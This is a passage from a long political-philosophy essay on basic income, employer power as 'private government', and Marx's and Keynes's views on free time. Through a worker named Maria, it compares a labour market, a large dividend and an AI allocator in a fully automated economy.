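Land and other inherited wealth would pay for only a small grant. Van Parijs estimated that gifts and bequests came to between 10 and 15 percent of national income, and taxing them heavily would discourage saving. So he argued that jobs are also assets. Employers often pay more than they need to, perhaps because well-paid staff work harder or because replacing them is expensive. If a job pays £600 a week and someone equally skilled would gladly do it for £450, whoever holds the job receives an "employment rent" of £150. Van Parijs would tax wages to capture as much of this rent as he could without shrinking the fund that pays for the grant. He concluded that people with attractive jobs, like himself, take more than their fair share, and that surfers do not.

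### The power to say no

The political philosopher Karl Widerquist also supports a basic income but thinks Van Parijs starts from the wrong kind of freedom. In *Why we demand an unconditional basic income* (2011), he objects that almost any public spending helps people do something they might want to do. A railway, a guaranteed job and a cash grant all add to real freedom, and nobody knows how to work out which adds most. Elizabeth Anderson, whose critique is also in the anthology, has a similar complaint. She thinks we owe one another particular freedoms, such as those that depend on education and health, and that a theory of freedom in general gives freedom from disease no priority over the freedom to be idle.

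Widerquist replaces this with a theory of "status freedom". He tries to separate free people from unfree ones, such as slaves and serfs, rather than measure how much freedom people have. A free person can cooperate with anyone who is willing and can refuse to serve other people. He calls this "effective control self-ownership", or the power to say no. The control must be "effective" because a legal right to refuse is little use to someone who would starve if she used it. The income must therefore be unconditional and large enough to cover basic needs. Half that amount would increase Maria's real freedom, but she would still have to take a job.

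*Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2013) uses a parable to illustrate the problem. A small casino in the Nevada desert runs unfair games, but anyone who dislikes them can live on the open land around it. Years later, casinos cover the whole state. Each owner says truthfully that nobody has to work for him in particular, and each denies responsibility for the overall situation. But a newcomer has nowhere to sleep and nothing to eat until she works for one of them.

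The parable explains better than the locked room how people can be forced when no individual forces them. It also explains why having forty restaurants to choose from does not make Maria much freer if she must work in one of them. The wrong does not depend on the owners' motives or number, so a single public owner would not correct it simply by being kind or democratic. The newcomer would still need a way to live without serving that owner.

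### The surfer

Widerquist's critics ask who would produce what people with this power consumed. John Rawls posed the question using the example of people who surf all day off Malibu. If a standard working day is eight hours, surfers have eight more hours of leisure than workers do. Rawls proposed to count this extra leisure as equal to everything the worst-off full-time workers receive. By that measure, surfers are not worse off than those workers, and they must find a way to support themselves.

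Stuart White turned this into a principle of reciprocity, under which people who willingly enjoy the benefits of social cooperation must contribute to it if they can. They need only do their bit, since requiring them to put in as much as they take out would punish those with little talent or poor health. In White's view, surfers who could work but choose to live on a basic income do not do their bit, and so they exploit the people who do.

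Van Parijs replied that surfers take only their share of land and job rents, and that a liberal state should not favour hard work over leisure. White accepted this for natural resources, which nobody made. But wages and most wealth come from people working together, so he thought only people willing to contribute had a claim to a share of them. Van Parijs partly acknowledges that someone has to work. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, examines how Van Parijs combines an unconditional income with a strong public work ethos, which would encourage people to work without forcing them to.

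Gijs Van Donselaar attacked even the claim to an equal share of land. In his example, Lazy wants to farm one of four plots and Crazy wants to farm the other three, so their wishes do not conflict. But if each owns two plots and may rent them out, Crazy has to pay Lazy for a plot he never wanted to farm. Van Donselaar calls this parasitism, because Lazy gains from Crazy's existence while she would be better off without him. The example shows that a dividend can pay people for giving up things they never wanted. But his test favours whoever wants most, and wanting more land does not obviously give Crazy a better claim to it.

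Widerquist thinks Van Parijs's appeal to neutrality fails, because a state should not be neutral between thieves and everyone else. He argues instead that property owners fail to reciprocate. For most of human history, people could hunt and gather without asking permission, but owners and governments have since taken over the land. People without property respect these claims to the land every day and get nothing in return. A basic income would compensate them for this, so they would not be getting something for nothing.

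This is the best of the replies, but it does not quite establish Widerquist's conclusion. He says that able-bodied adults could meet their own needs if others left them enough resources. That is true of Maria, but someone too ill to farm or hunt would gain little from access to land. She needs other people's help, and the argument for giving it to her must rest on something besides compensation for lost land. Fair compensation for a share of wild land also might not pay for a decent life in a modern city.

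### When nobody needs workers

Marx quotes the economist Sismondi's remark that the capacity for labour "is nothing unless it is sold". In a fully automated economy without guaranteed provision (regime A), almost nobody would buy it. Maria would still have both of the freedoms Marx attributes to wage workers, the right to sell her labour and the lack of anything else to sell. No one would force her to work, but she could not earn a living by working.

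Most of the ways out of the working class that Cohen counted would close as well. A worker usually got out by saving wages until he could buy a shop, which then had to sell things that customers could not get more cheaply elsewhere. Without wages to save, and with machines as competitors, few people could do this. Those without property would no longer be individually free to leave their class, so Cohen would not need the idea of collective unfreedom to describe their position.

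Van Parijs's basic income would lose the employment rents that made it large enough to live on. Owners of machines and land would receive that money instead, and he could extend his principle of equal shares to it. But the wealth he proposed to tax was mainly inheritances and gifts, so he would need a further argument for taxing a living owner who had bought her robots with her own earnings. He could perhaps say that owning robots in such an economy is like holding a good job today, because it shuts out other people who could use the position equally well.

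The reciprocity objection becomes much weaker if machines do all the necessary work. White's duty to contribute applies only to people who can, and a surfer would then leave nothing undone and live off nobody's labour. White had already made an exception for inherited machines. He imagined five people who arrive on an island and find machines built by an earlier generation that has died. He thought each of them could take an equal share of the machines without exploiting the others, because the machines were there before the five began to cooperate. He doubted that such wealth could pay for a substantial basic income, but it might if machines produced nearly everything. In a passage quoted in the Basic Income Earth Network's notice of *Basic Income And Social Democracy*, Van Parijs says that most of our income is already a gift from nature and from past investment and invention, and full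 automation would bring that claim much closer to the truth.

Some of the objection would remain. People might still want human carers or human jurors, and a society could fairly ask everyone to take a turn. Van Donselaar's charge of parasitism would also remain, because it concerns land, and machines cannot make more land.

Widerquist's power to say no would lose much of its original purpose, since few people would want anyone's labour. It would still protect a parent whose spouse controls the family's money, which is one of his examples. His case for compensation would also become stronger, because owners would still keep other people off the land but would no longer offer them jobs.

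But people would depend on whoever supplied their income. BIEN's review of his book describes a person without property as unfree because she relies on owners for her basic needs, whether through a job, state benefits or some other arrangement. By that standard, a monthly payment or a home from an allocator does not make Maria free if the provider can take it away. She would also have less bargaining power than she has now. If all the cooks in her town quit today, the restaurants would have to close. People living on guaranteed provision could not put that kind of pressure on their provider, because it would not need anything from them.

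## Are employers a form of private government?

Maria must work for somebody because she needs a wage, but that doesn't explain how much of her life her employer may control. In *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that US employers are allowed to control far more than most people realise, and that "government" is the right word for what they do. She first made the case in two lectures at Princeton, which she published in 2017 as the book *Private Government*, with four commentaries and her reply.

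Anderson begins her second lecture by describing an ordinary American workplace as if it were an unnamed society. Almost everyone in it has a superior, whose orders can change without notice or appeal. The rulers own all the equipment and plan production centrally. They may read people's email, search their bodies and punish them for their politics or their choice of partner. They cannot imprison anyone, but they can exile people, which means firing them, and most exiles can only move to another society of the same kind. Anderson expects most Americans to call these people unfree, and only then reveals that she is describing a workplace.

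She calls such workplaces "communist dictatorships", though she concedes that firms have weaker punishments than states and are usually easier to leave. Her argument depends more on how she defines "government" and "private" than on this label.

### What makes a government private

Anderson defines a government as existing wherever some people have the authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, in at least one part of life, so the state is one government among many. She thinks people understood this better before the nineteenth century, and quotes a 1776 letter in which John Adams assumes that parents govern children and masters govern apprentices. The owner of the restaurant where Maria works governs her in this sense, because he can tell her what to cook and cut her shifts if she refuses.

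Anderson calls something private from you if it is none of your business, so that you may have no right to know about it, to have your interests counted or to help decide it. A club's accounts are private from outsiders but public to its members. A government is private from the people it rules if they have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. This does not depend on ownership by private investors, so an absolute monarchy is a private government even though it is a state. Citizens made some states public through centuries of struggle, and Anderson sees nothing in the nature of a state that guarantees this.

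Anderson considers workers under private government dominated, much like the favourites of an absolute monarch, who may pay them well and leave them alone but can still throw them into a dungeon on a whim.

### How markets were supposed to abolish bosses

Anderson thinks people overlook employers' power because they still use arguments for the market from a time when it seemed likely to free most people from having a boss. The Levellers, a radical democratic movement in the English Civil War, defended private property and free trade. In their day, guilds could fine and jail their own members for breaking rules about prices, and state-granted monopolies kept small traders out of some lines of business. The Levellers expected that without these monopolies many more people could work for themselves.

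Adam Smith had a similar hope that commerce would free people from "servile dependency", an effect he considered more important than wealth. A feudal lord had little to spend his surplus on, so he fed a thousand retainers, who had nothing to give in return and therefore had to obey him. Once trade developed, the lord could buy diamond buckles instead. The craftsmen who made them had many customers, and no single customer provided enough of their living to command them. Smith also expected free markets to favour small firms, and the pin factory he described had only ten workers.

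This was nearly true for free men in early America, since most of them were farmers, artisans or merchants working for themselves. Abraham Lincoln could still describe wage labour as a stage of life. In his account, a penniless beginner worked for wages, saved enough to buy tools or land, worked for himself, and eventually hired a beginner of his own. Lincoln blamed lifelong wage labour on a "dependent nature", improvidence, folly or bad luck. Anderson compares this to blaming the people left standing in a game of musical chairs. Cohen makes the same point with his example of a locked room that only one of the ten prisoners can leave.

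Anderson admits that this ideal left out wives, whose unpaid work made their husbands' independence possible. Sandrine Blanc (2018) reports in her review, *Private Government*, that two of Anderson's commentators doubted that early markets were as egalitarian as she suggests, partly because some self-employed people could not make a living from their trade. Anderson accepted much of this, but replied that changes in the workplace did far more damage to the ideal.

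The Industrial Revolution made self-employment unrealistic for most workers, because few could afford a steam-powered mill and running one took many people. It also separated bosses from their workers. A master who worked beside his journeymen could hardly impose a pace or a level of danger that he would not accept himself, but a factory owner who worked in another building could. Defenders of the market kept praising the independence it gave people, although most people now spent their working lives under someone else's orders.

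### What an American employer may do

Most US workers are employed "at will", which means that either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, with legal exceptions for discrimination, union activity, and family and medical leave. Anderson infers that employers who may fire workers for almost anything can, in effect, make rules about almost anything, including what workers do at home. Anderson estimates that only about half of US workers have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty. In many places, Maria's boss could fire her for supporting the wrong candidate on Facebook.

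Some employers have taken this power to extremes. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors to workers' homes without warning. It paid five dollars a day only to those who kept their homes clean, avoided alcohol and took in no lodgers. Nabisco once threatened to suspend women on its production lines for using the bathroom, and ordered them to urinate in their clothes. Federal regulators did not require employers to recognise a right to use the bathroom until 1998. Penn State University threatened to charge staff $100 a month if they refused to answer a health survey that asked about their sex lives and finances. It dropped the charge in 2013 after an uproar, so public pressure can sometimes restrain an employer when the law does not.

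These cases don't show how often employers use the powers they have. Anderson grants that competition, custom and ordinary decency keep most employers from using them fully. To show that the problem is widespread, she cites a 2008 Zogby survey, published by the Workplace Democracy Association, in which a quarter of working Americans described their employer as a dictatorship. She estimates that another 55 percent of workers lack the power to set their own terms and are, in her view, one bad managerial decision away from agreeing. Her estimate does not measure how many of them feel oppressed.

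Surveillance makes it easier for employers to exercise powers they previously left unused. LPE Project's *Democratizing the Workplace* describes vendors that track employees' waist sizes and exercise habits, and systems that monitor their moods and voice levels. A restaurant owner who wanted to know whether his cooks were cheerful once had to stand in the kitchen and watch them. If software can watch workers all day, the limits on a boss's time protect them much less.

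### Why firms have bosses at all

Economists explain the existence of bosses with the theory of the firm, which began with Ronald Coase in 1937. Coase asked why people work under a manager instead of buying and selling each other's services in a market. He answered that making and enforcing all those contracts costs too much.

Between the Civil War and the First World War, some New England factories tried to do without managers. Independent contractors each made one part of a product and sold it to the contractor responsible for the next stage. Because neighbouring contractors had nobody else to deal with, they hoarded information and delayed improvements to get better terms when they renegotiated. They also wore out the machines too quickly. Factories run by managers replaced this system. No contract could list every change in advance, and a manager can make changes without negotiating each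 one. If the pastry cook is ill, for example, a restaurant manager can tell another employee to make the desserts.

Anderson accepts this explanation, but it only justifies orders about work, such as making desserts, and not orders about Maria's politics. The need for a manager also doesn't show that he should be unaccountable. Somebody has to decide who makes the desserts, but the staff could still have a right to appeal the manager's decisions or vote on who holds the job. Anderson thinks the law determines how much power managers have, since employment at will gives them every power that no other rule takes away.

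Two later economists, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, denied in 1972 that employers have any authority, writing that firing a worker is no different from ceasing to buy from a grocer. Anderson answers that a grocer remains independent after a sale, whereas a worker has to go wherever her labour goes. She adds that a worker who quits doesn't remove the boss and usually loses her right to unemployment insurance. She compares the claim that the freedom to leave abolishes authority to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Quitting a restaurant job is much easier than leaving Italy, however, and while the comparison shows that authority can survive a right to leave, it doesn't show how much that right limits it.

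### Can workers simply leave?

Econlib's *Exit and Voice* (2012) argues simply that anyone who dislikes how Walmart treats its staff should go and work for Costco. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more careful version of this argument in *Tanner lecture comment* (2015). He agrees that many jobs are too hard to leave, but blames this largely on regulation and tax law, which tie health insurance, pensions and immigration status to particular jobs. Where leaving is easy, he sees little reason to worry about employers' power, because companies that want talented staff have to treat people decently. He also thinks the abuses Anderson describes are relatively few.

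Cowen also argues that employers need discretion to protect other workers. If a cook posts racist jokes online, his colleagues may want him fired, and no contract could specify every kind of behaviour that would make someone unbearable to work with. This is a conflict among workers, whereas Anderson tends to describe conflicts between workers and their boss.

Much of the disagreement concerns monopsony, which strictly means a market with only one buyer. Cowen says Anderson offers little evidence of it, and cites a study which found that Walmart has no significant monopsony power in most of the United States. Chetan Cetty replies in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* that employers can have power over wages even when there are many of them, because finding an equally good job takes time and money. Cetty wrote this review for an Economic Policy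 Institute project on unequal power at work, and Anderson wrote the preface, so it is an ally's defence, but it cites evidence that Cowen does not address in his comment.

Economists often measure a firm's power over wages by how many workers it would lose if it cut their pay. In a perfectly competitive market, even a tiny cut would make every worker leave, so the firm must pay workers the full amount that the last person hired adds to its revenue. If a restaurant would eventually lose 4 percent of its staff after a 1 percent pay cut, its most profitable wage in the standard model is four-fifths of that amount, and if it would lose only 1 percent, its most profitable wage is half. Cetty cites a 2018 review by Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen, which found strong evidence of such power across the economic literature and concluded that it reduces wages by a sizable amount.

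Cowen also replies that, however large this power is, power over wages need not mean tyranny, since an employer might offer workers more freedom so that he could pay them even less. He adds that because governments tax wages but not a relaxed dress code, workers may already be getting too much freedom and too little cash. This is a fair objection to inferring oppressive rules from low pay alone. But it implies that, other things being equal, workers with worse conditions should receive higher pay, and Cetty cites a 2018 study by Nicole Maestas and colleagues, who observed that research had often found the opposite. He also cites evidence that the workers with the least bargaining power face the greatest risk of injury and receive the least extra pay for it.

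Contracts can also make leaving harder. A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining a rival firm, often for years. In a survey of 11,505 people that Cetty cites, 18.1 percent were working under such a clause, which would be about 28 million Americans. More than 30 percent of those with a clause first heard about it after accepting the job. Alan Krueger and Eric Posner found that 21 percent of workers earning less than the median were or had been subject to one, so the clauses are not limited to highly paid engineers who know company secrets. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the Commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025.

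Most workers cannot turn to self-employment either. Cetty reports that only 6.9 percent of US workers were self-employed in their main job in 2017 and that, according to tax data, about 1 percent of the workforce earned anything from online platforms such as Uber in 2016. On this evidence, the right to quit limits what employers can do, but far less than the example of Walmart and Costco suggests. It protects a software engineer with several job offers much better than it protects Maria, who has two months' rent in the bank.

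### What exactly is wrong with having a boss?

Blanc reports that the philosopher Niko Kolodny, in his commentary, asked what is wrong with being subject to someone else's will, apart from actual abuse. Kolodny also pointed out that Anderson's focus on government misses people who do hard work at home, or under the supervision of clients instead of a boss. And he asked why she does not demand full democracy at work if private government is as bad as she says.

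Kolodny argues that inequality matters more than subjection to an "alien will". In *Private Authoritarianism*, Wade Lee Hudson (2019) quotes him as saying that an ideal state's laws are democratic, "whereas McDonald's laws are oligarchic". Both McDonald's and a democratic state tell people what to do, but citizens share equally in making the state's laws. Philip Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that Kolodny has since challenged the place of non-domination in republican political theory more generally.

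Anderson largely agreed that inequality is the problem. In her view, private government at work makes employees inferior in authority, in esteem and in how much their interests count. She stopped short of endorsing full workplace democracy for practical reasons, because states and firms differ too much for experience with one to show what would work in the other. Her wish to experiment is sensible, but as Blanc observes, it leaves open how much democracy workers should give up for coordination.

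If Kolodny is right, even a boss as decent as Maria's does not solve the problem, because he gives her orders and takes none from her.

### Exit, law and voice

The first of four remedies Anderson considers is to make it easier to leave a job, for example by restricting non-compete clauses. Cowen would also separate health insurance and immigration status from jobs. Cetty describes a proposal by Jessica Flanigan, another critic, for a basic income, but objects that it is politically far off. That objection matters for workers today, but not for regime B, the market with a large dividend, where everyone already has a basic income.

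Anderson also replies to people who rely on exit by comparing employment to marriage. Under the old English law of coverture, a wife lost the right to own property or make contracts, and her husband could control her movements. Letting either spouse divorce at will would have helped, but Anderson says that women could still object to a form of marriage that gave husbands almost all the power, because a free choice among bad options does not justify the options. This argument works well against employment at will, since most people have to accept some employer, but less well against regime B, where Maria could live comfortably without working for anyone.

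The second remedy is the rule of law. A state's traffic laws let drivers choose where they go, but Walmart tells its drivers what to collect, where to take it and which road to use. Because managers need such detailed and flexible authority, Anderson doubts that all the usual legal protections can apply at work. Firms can still give workers notice of the rules and a fair hearing before punishing them, and many large ones already do so on some matters, such as sexual harassment.

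She would also give workers something like a bill of rights, protecting their politics, speech and sex lives outside work. European laws against workplace bullying already go further than American ones. But such rights set only a minimum, and the authorities enforce them poorly for the workers who need them most.

So Anderson thinks nothing can replace the remaining remedy, giving workers a voice in running the firm. In a survey by Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers, 85 percent of American workers said they would like management and workers to run firms jointly. Unions have been the main source of such a voice in the United States, but by 2014 they represented only 6.6 percent of private-sector workers. Worker-owned firms are another possibility, but Cowen warns that they may be less free than they sound, because colleagues who share the profits have a reason to watch one another.

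Anderson is most hopeful about German co-determination, in which employees' representatives sit on company boards. Cowen cites a 2002 study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid that put its cost at about 26 percent of shareholder value, a loss he attributes to lower productivity. Anderson asks why that should count against the Germans if workers receive more of the proceeds. Later evidence also casts doubt on the idea that giving workers power discourages investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that ended compulsory worker representation for new companies. They found that companies with workers on the board invested more. This finding is about efficiency and does not show whether employees were freer.

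Amanda Jaret, a union lawyer, is more sceptical in *Envisioning Worker Voice in the Private Government(s) of the Twenty-First Century*. She thinks cooperative schemes can lull employees into believing they have more protection than they do. She also points out that many people now work for subcontractors or through apps, so it is hard to tell who governs them. A seat on a subcontractor's board does little for workers if the subcontractor's biggest customer sets the pace of work. One of her suggestions is sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry at once.

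### An economy with no employees

Anderson's remedies would keep the market but make employers accountable to the people they govern. In a note, she accepts Hayek's argument against comprehensive central planning. Her work therefore supports the claim that markets leave many people under someone else's power, but not the further claim that an allocator should replace the market.

Full automation would give people what the Levellers hoped free trade would bring, a life without a master at work. In regime C, where an allocator provides everyone with goods directly, nobody could fire Maria or send her home for talking back. But Anderson's definitions would apply to the allocator too. If it could take away her kitchen when she broke its rules, it would govern her cooking. If she had no right to know those rules, join with others to change them or appeal its decisions, this government would be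 private from her, even if the public officially owned every machine.

An allocator might do better by Kolodny's standard. If everyone were equally subject to it and had an equal say in its aims, nobody would be anyone else's inferior. If a small group set its aims, that group would have much the same relation to everyone else as the owners of McDonald's have to the people who work there.

Anderson's workers can at least move from one employer's dictatorship to another's. Under a single allocator, Maria would be more like Smith's retainers, who all depended on one lord for food. Unlike them, she would have a right to be provided for, but that right would protect her only if someone other than the allocator could enforce it.

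## What would people be free to do if no one had to work?

Suppose an AI allocator provided for everyone and nobody could take the provision away. Maria would wake up on Monday with her rent, food and medical care covered and nowhere she had to be. People who think this would make her free often quote Marx, who wrote that "the true realm of freedom" lies beyond the work people have to do. However, the passage supports the case for free time more clearly than the case for an allocator.

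### Marx's two realms

The phrase appears near the end of Marx's *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels put together from Marx's manuscripts and published in 1894. Marx's realm of necessity includes all the work people must do to satisfy their wants. He thinks every society has one, whatever its form of production. It grows as people develop, because they want more, although their power to satisfy those wants grows too.

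People can have only limited freedom inside this realm. Marx says this freedom consists in "the associated producers" bringing their dealings with nature under common control, instead of letting blind forces rule them. They would also work with as little effort as possible and in conditions fit for human beings. People exercise this freedom together, by deciding what to produce and how.

Marx distinguishes necessary work from what people do for its own sake, such as learning the violin. Such activities still depend on necessary work, because people need food, and they take time, so Marx calls a shorter working day their basic prerequisite. He argues that any society must produce more than its workers consume, so that it can insure against accidents and expand. In his example, workers who need nine hours to produce what they consume and three more for this surplus work a twelve-hour day. If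 better methods cut the nine hours to three, they can do the same three hours of surplus work in a six-hour day.

Marx thought that under capitalism, employers would claim most of the time that machines saved. In *The Fragment on Machines*, part of the *Grundrisse* notebooks he wrote in 1858, he imagines a factory so automated that the worker stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator". Output then depends far more on science than on hours of labour. But employers still profit from labour time, so they use the saved hours to produce more goods instead of sending people home. If workers controlled the surplus, Marx says, a society would measure its wealth by its disposable time. He quotes an anonymous 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

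Marx adds that machinery would be just as useful if nobody owned it as capital. So the same machines can affect freedom very differently depending on who controls them. In regime A, the market without a guaranteed income, most people would have plenty of time but nothing to live on.

Marx assumed that some necessary labour would always remain. Even if machines did all of it, people would still have to decide how much land to farm, which wants to satisfy first and how much to leave for their grandchildren. Marx thought people could be free within the realm of necessity by making such decisions together. An allocator that decided for them would give them as much free time as they wanted but take away this freedom. Anyone who quotes the passage to support regime C, in which an allocator controls production, has to explain why that loss doesn't matter.

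### Who gets what

Marx said more about distribution in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on a draft programme for the German socialist party. He expected a communist society to pass through two phases. In the first, people receive certificates for the hours they work. If Maria worked six hours and society kept two of them for new machines, schools, health care and people unable to work, she could take goods that took four hours to make. A childless colleague who worked the same hours would get the same amount, though Maria has a child to feed. Marx considered this defect unavoidable in a society that had just emerged from capitalism.

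In the higher phase of communist society, as Marx described it, each person contributes according to ability and receives according to need. He thought this would be possible only once wealth was much more abundant and labour had become "life's prime want".

Only the higher phase of communism, as Marx describes it, resembles guaranteed provision. In the first phase, a healthy adult who preferred to surf could use the common services but would earn no labor certificates. Marx doesn't say who would compare people's needs when two cooks want the same kitchen.

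### Should work disappear or become free?

Marx wrote in *Capital* that freedom begins where necessary labour ends, but in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* he expected people to want work more than anything else. Hannah Arendt complained in *The Human Condition* (1958) that Marx defined human beings by their labour and then led them into a society that no longer needed that labour. The political scientist Iring Fetscher traces the problem she raised to Marx's unclear concept of labour, and thinks Marx's *Grundrisse* helps to resolve it.

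In those notebooks Marx criticises Adam Smith for treating work only as a sacrifice of rest. In a passage reproduced in the World Socialist Movement's *Labour under socialism*, he says that overcoming obstacles can itself be liberating. He argues that work has repelled slaves, serfs and wage labourers because other people forced it on them. He also rejects the utopian socialist Charles Fourier's hope that free work would be mere amusement, giving the example of composing music, which he calls "the most intense exertion". He expected free time to change people, so that they would return to production with new knowledge and abilities.

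This removes most of the contradiction. Marx wanted to end compulsion and reduce necessary work, and he expected people to keep working hard at things they had chosen. But the two later texts still differ on necessary work. In *Capital* it remains a realm of necessity however well people organise it, whereas in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* people would want to do it. A machine that took over the last hour of necessary work would complete Marx's project if *Capital* is right, but if the *Critique* is right, it would deprive people of something they wanted to do for one another.

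### Keynes's fifteen hours

In his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. People would still feel an urge to work, but a fifteen-hour week would satisfy it. He worried more about how they would use their free time, since few had any practice at it.

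Keynes was right about income. Output per person in Britain and the United States has already grown by an amount within the range he predicted, with a few years of his forecast left. Working hours have fallen much less. Factory workers in the United States commonly worked about sixty hours a week in the late nineteenth century. By 1940 federal law required employers to pay most of them extra for anything over forty, and a full-time job still takes about that long. According to OECD figures for 2023, American workers averaged roughly 1,800 hours a year and German workers roughly 1,340, or about 35 and 26 hours a week spread over the whole year. Longer holidays and more part-time jobs in Germany explain much of the difference. Both countries have much the same machines, so technology alone cannot determine how long people work.

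Keynes had set aside one possible reason for his mistake. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to be ahead of others, and admitted that this desire might never be satisfied. Marx similarly remarked that necessity expands with people's wants. But few employees can choose their own hours, so we can't infer that people simply preferred more goods to more leisure. Someone who would happily take a fifth less pay for a four-day week often finds that no employer in her trade offers one.

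### Demanding less work

In *The Problem with Work* (2011), the American political theorist Kathi Weeks argues that people accept long working hours because of the work ethic, the belief that paid work is a duty and a test of character. This belief makes long hours look like a fact of life instead of a political choice. She defends a basic income and a thirty-hour week without loss of pay. She avoids the usual argument that shorter hours would help families, because that argument could easily leave women with more unpaid work at home. She wants people to have time to discover what else they might want to do, so she refuses to specify what the time is for.

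Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams add full automation to these demands in *Inventing the Future* (2015). Their idea of "synthetic freedom", so called because a society has to build it, is close to Van Parijs's real freedom. They expect a broad movement to win these changes through democratic politics, and individuals to decide what to do with that freedom.

Aaron Bastani is more optimistic about technology. His *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) argues that solar power, artificial intelligence, gene editing and asteroid mining will make energy, labour and materials extremely cheap. He would have governments provide free housing, health care, education, transport and information. Elected governments, public banks, local councils and worker-owned firms would share control of the economy. Social Europe's *Time for postcapitalism* similarly proposes that the state supply a basic income and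 basic services alongside co-operatives and other non-market providers.

Bastani's forecast is most plausible for things people can copy, such as films. It does not apply to land, and if everything else became cheap, people would probably compete harder for good locations.

### Abundance without a threshold

The economic historian Aaron Benanav thinks it is a mistake to wait for machines to produce abundance. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he argues that abundance is a social relationship, not a level of technology. People live in abundance when they can count on having what they need to live, whatever happens in their dealings with others. For example, someone could leave a job, a partner or a town without risking their home or their next meal. Benanav argues that a society could arrange this before full automation by guaranteeing that everyone's needs are met and sharing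 out the remaining work.

Benanav seems right about security, since a rich country can have enough food for everyone and still let some people go hungry. But technology still affects how much work people have to share. If guaranteeing everyone a decent life takes thirty hours of work a week from each adult, people will have much less of Marx's free time than if it takes five. Benanav's point therefore weakens the case for waiting more than the case for automation.

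In a two-part essay for the *New Left Review*, Benanav describes an economy that would abolish wage labour and private accumulation of capital but keep markets (Benanav, 2025; second part published in Spanish as *Más allá del capitalismo—2*). People would receive basic services, a basic income and extra pay for work, and could spend the money on consumer goods of their choice. They could not buy productive assets with it, because firms would trade with one another in a separate currency that could not be saved or converted into personal income. Bodies resembling guilds or trade unions would pay workers, so nobody would depend on an employer for an income.

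Investment boards would decide which industries expand. Their members would include elected representatives of workers as well as consumers, local communities and technical experts. Benanav summarises his proposals in *Beyond capitalism* (2026), where he counts shorter working hours among the returns the boards should look for, along with cleaner energy and better care.

Benanav's reason for giving the choice to boards is also an argument against an allocator. Suppose a town can afford one of three projects. The first would cut pollution by ten units and save each worker one hour a week, the second would cut pollution by four units and save three hours, and the third would cut pollution by three units and save one hour. A computer can reject the third project because the first cuts more pollution and saves as much time. It cannot choose between the remaining two unless someone specifies how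 much clean air an hour of free time is worth. Benanav denies that such values reduce to a common measure, so he thinks no algorithm can make the final choice for people. His talk *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025) therefore looks for procedures that still work when people permanently disagree.

Parson suggests that people vote on a few broad settings and let the machine do the rest. That would produce a decision, but people would have to fix the value of clean air before they had seen the projects. Faced with a choice between an actual park and a free afternoon, they might find that they disagreed with their earlier vote. Benanav uses computers for forecasting. Anybody could use an open ledger of transactions to test what a different investment might do, but the boards would make the choice.

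This still leaves Maria with less formal economic liberty than she would have under regime B, the market with a large dividend. She could spend her income on meals out but could not save it to open a restaurant. In Benanav's model, investment boards set up firms, including one-person businesses, so she would have to persuade a board to back her. She could at least vote for some of its members and argue with them in public.

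### A decentralised version

In *Anarchist Automation*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) goes further in spreading power. He divides the economy into layers such as energy, food, manufacturing and communication, and requires at least two independent ways of providing each one. No provider may withhold the data or equipment a person needs to switch to another. Local councils would govern together through delegates they could recall. He does not want to abolish the state, which would still fund research and regulate.

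His rule for distribution depends on what it costs to make one more unit of a good. If that cost is below some threshold, people take what they need for free, as long as total requests stay within an ecological budget. With a threshold of one cent, Maria could copy any cookbook for free, but a new stove would still have a price based on its cost. Everyone would also have a right to a minimum of scarce necessities such as food and energy, whether or not they could contribute.

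This gives people somewhere else to go if a provider treats them badly, which a single allocator cannot do. But Garrido-Merchán leaves some of the hardest problems open, including who sets the threshold and how to ration when requests exceed the ecological budget. His examples also show that power can still be concentrated under a decentralised constitution. In Rojava, the autonomous region of north-east Syria, local councils send recallable delegates to higher ones, but he cites an independent assessment that a single party has dominated the councils in practice. He uses Linux, the free operating system, as a model of common ownership, but companies pay programmers to write roughly four-fifths of recent contributions to it.

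None of these writers puts a single allocator in charge. Marx wanted associated producers to decide, Bastani relies mainly on elected governments, Benanav on boards, and Garrido-Merchán on federated councils. Their shared goal of secure provision and free time supports the Release premise, but they give little support to regime C. A defender of C could reply that associated people would use the allocator as a tool to carry out their decisions. That is possible, but the more the allocator decides for them, the less of Marx's common control they keep.

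### How people live without work

Many people already live without paid work, though in societies where most adults have it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of several such groups for Google DeepMind. Unemployed people fare badly, and lost income explains only part of it. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers' death rate was 79 percent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 percent higher twenty years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so a safety net does not prevent all of the harm. However, some research finds that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives as a whole but feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs, because they spend more of the day on things they enjoy.

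In large American surveys, more than 90 percent of retired people say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found little change in wellbeing for about 70 percent of them, a dip and then a recovery for about 25 percent, and steady improvement for the rest. It included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring, which may make the results look better than they should. But comparisons between countries with different pension ages suggest that stopping work early makes people's memory and reasoning decline faster.

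Whether people chose not to work explains much of the contrast. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say they were forced to retire, and they report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers account for earlier health and income. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

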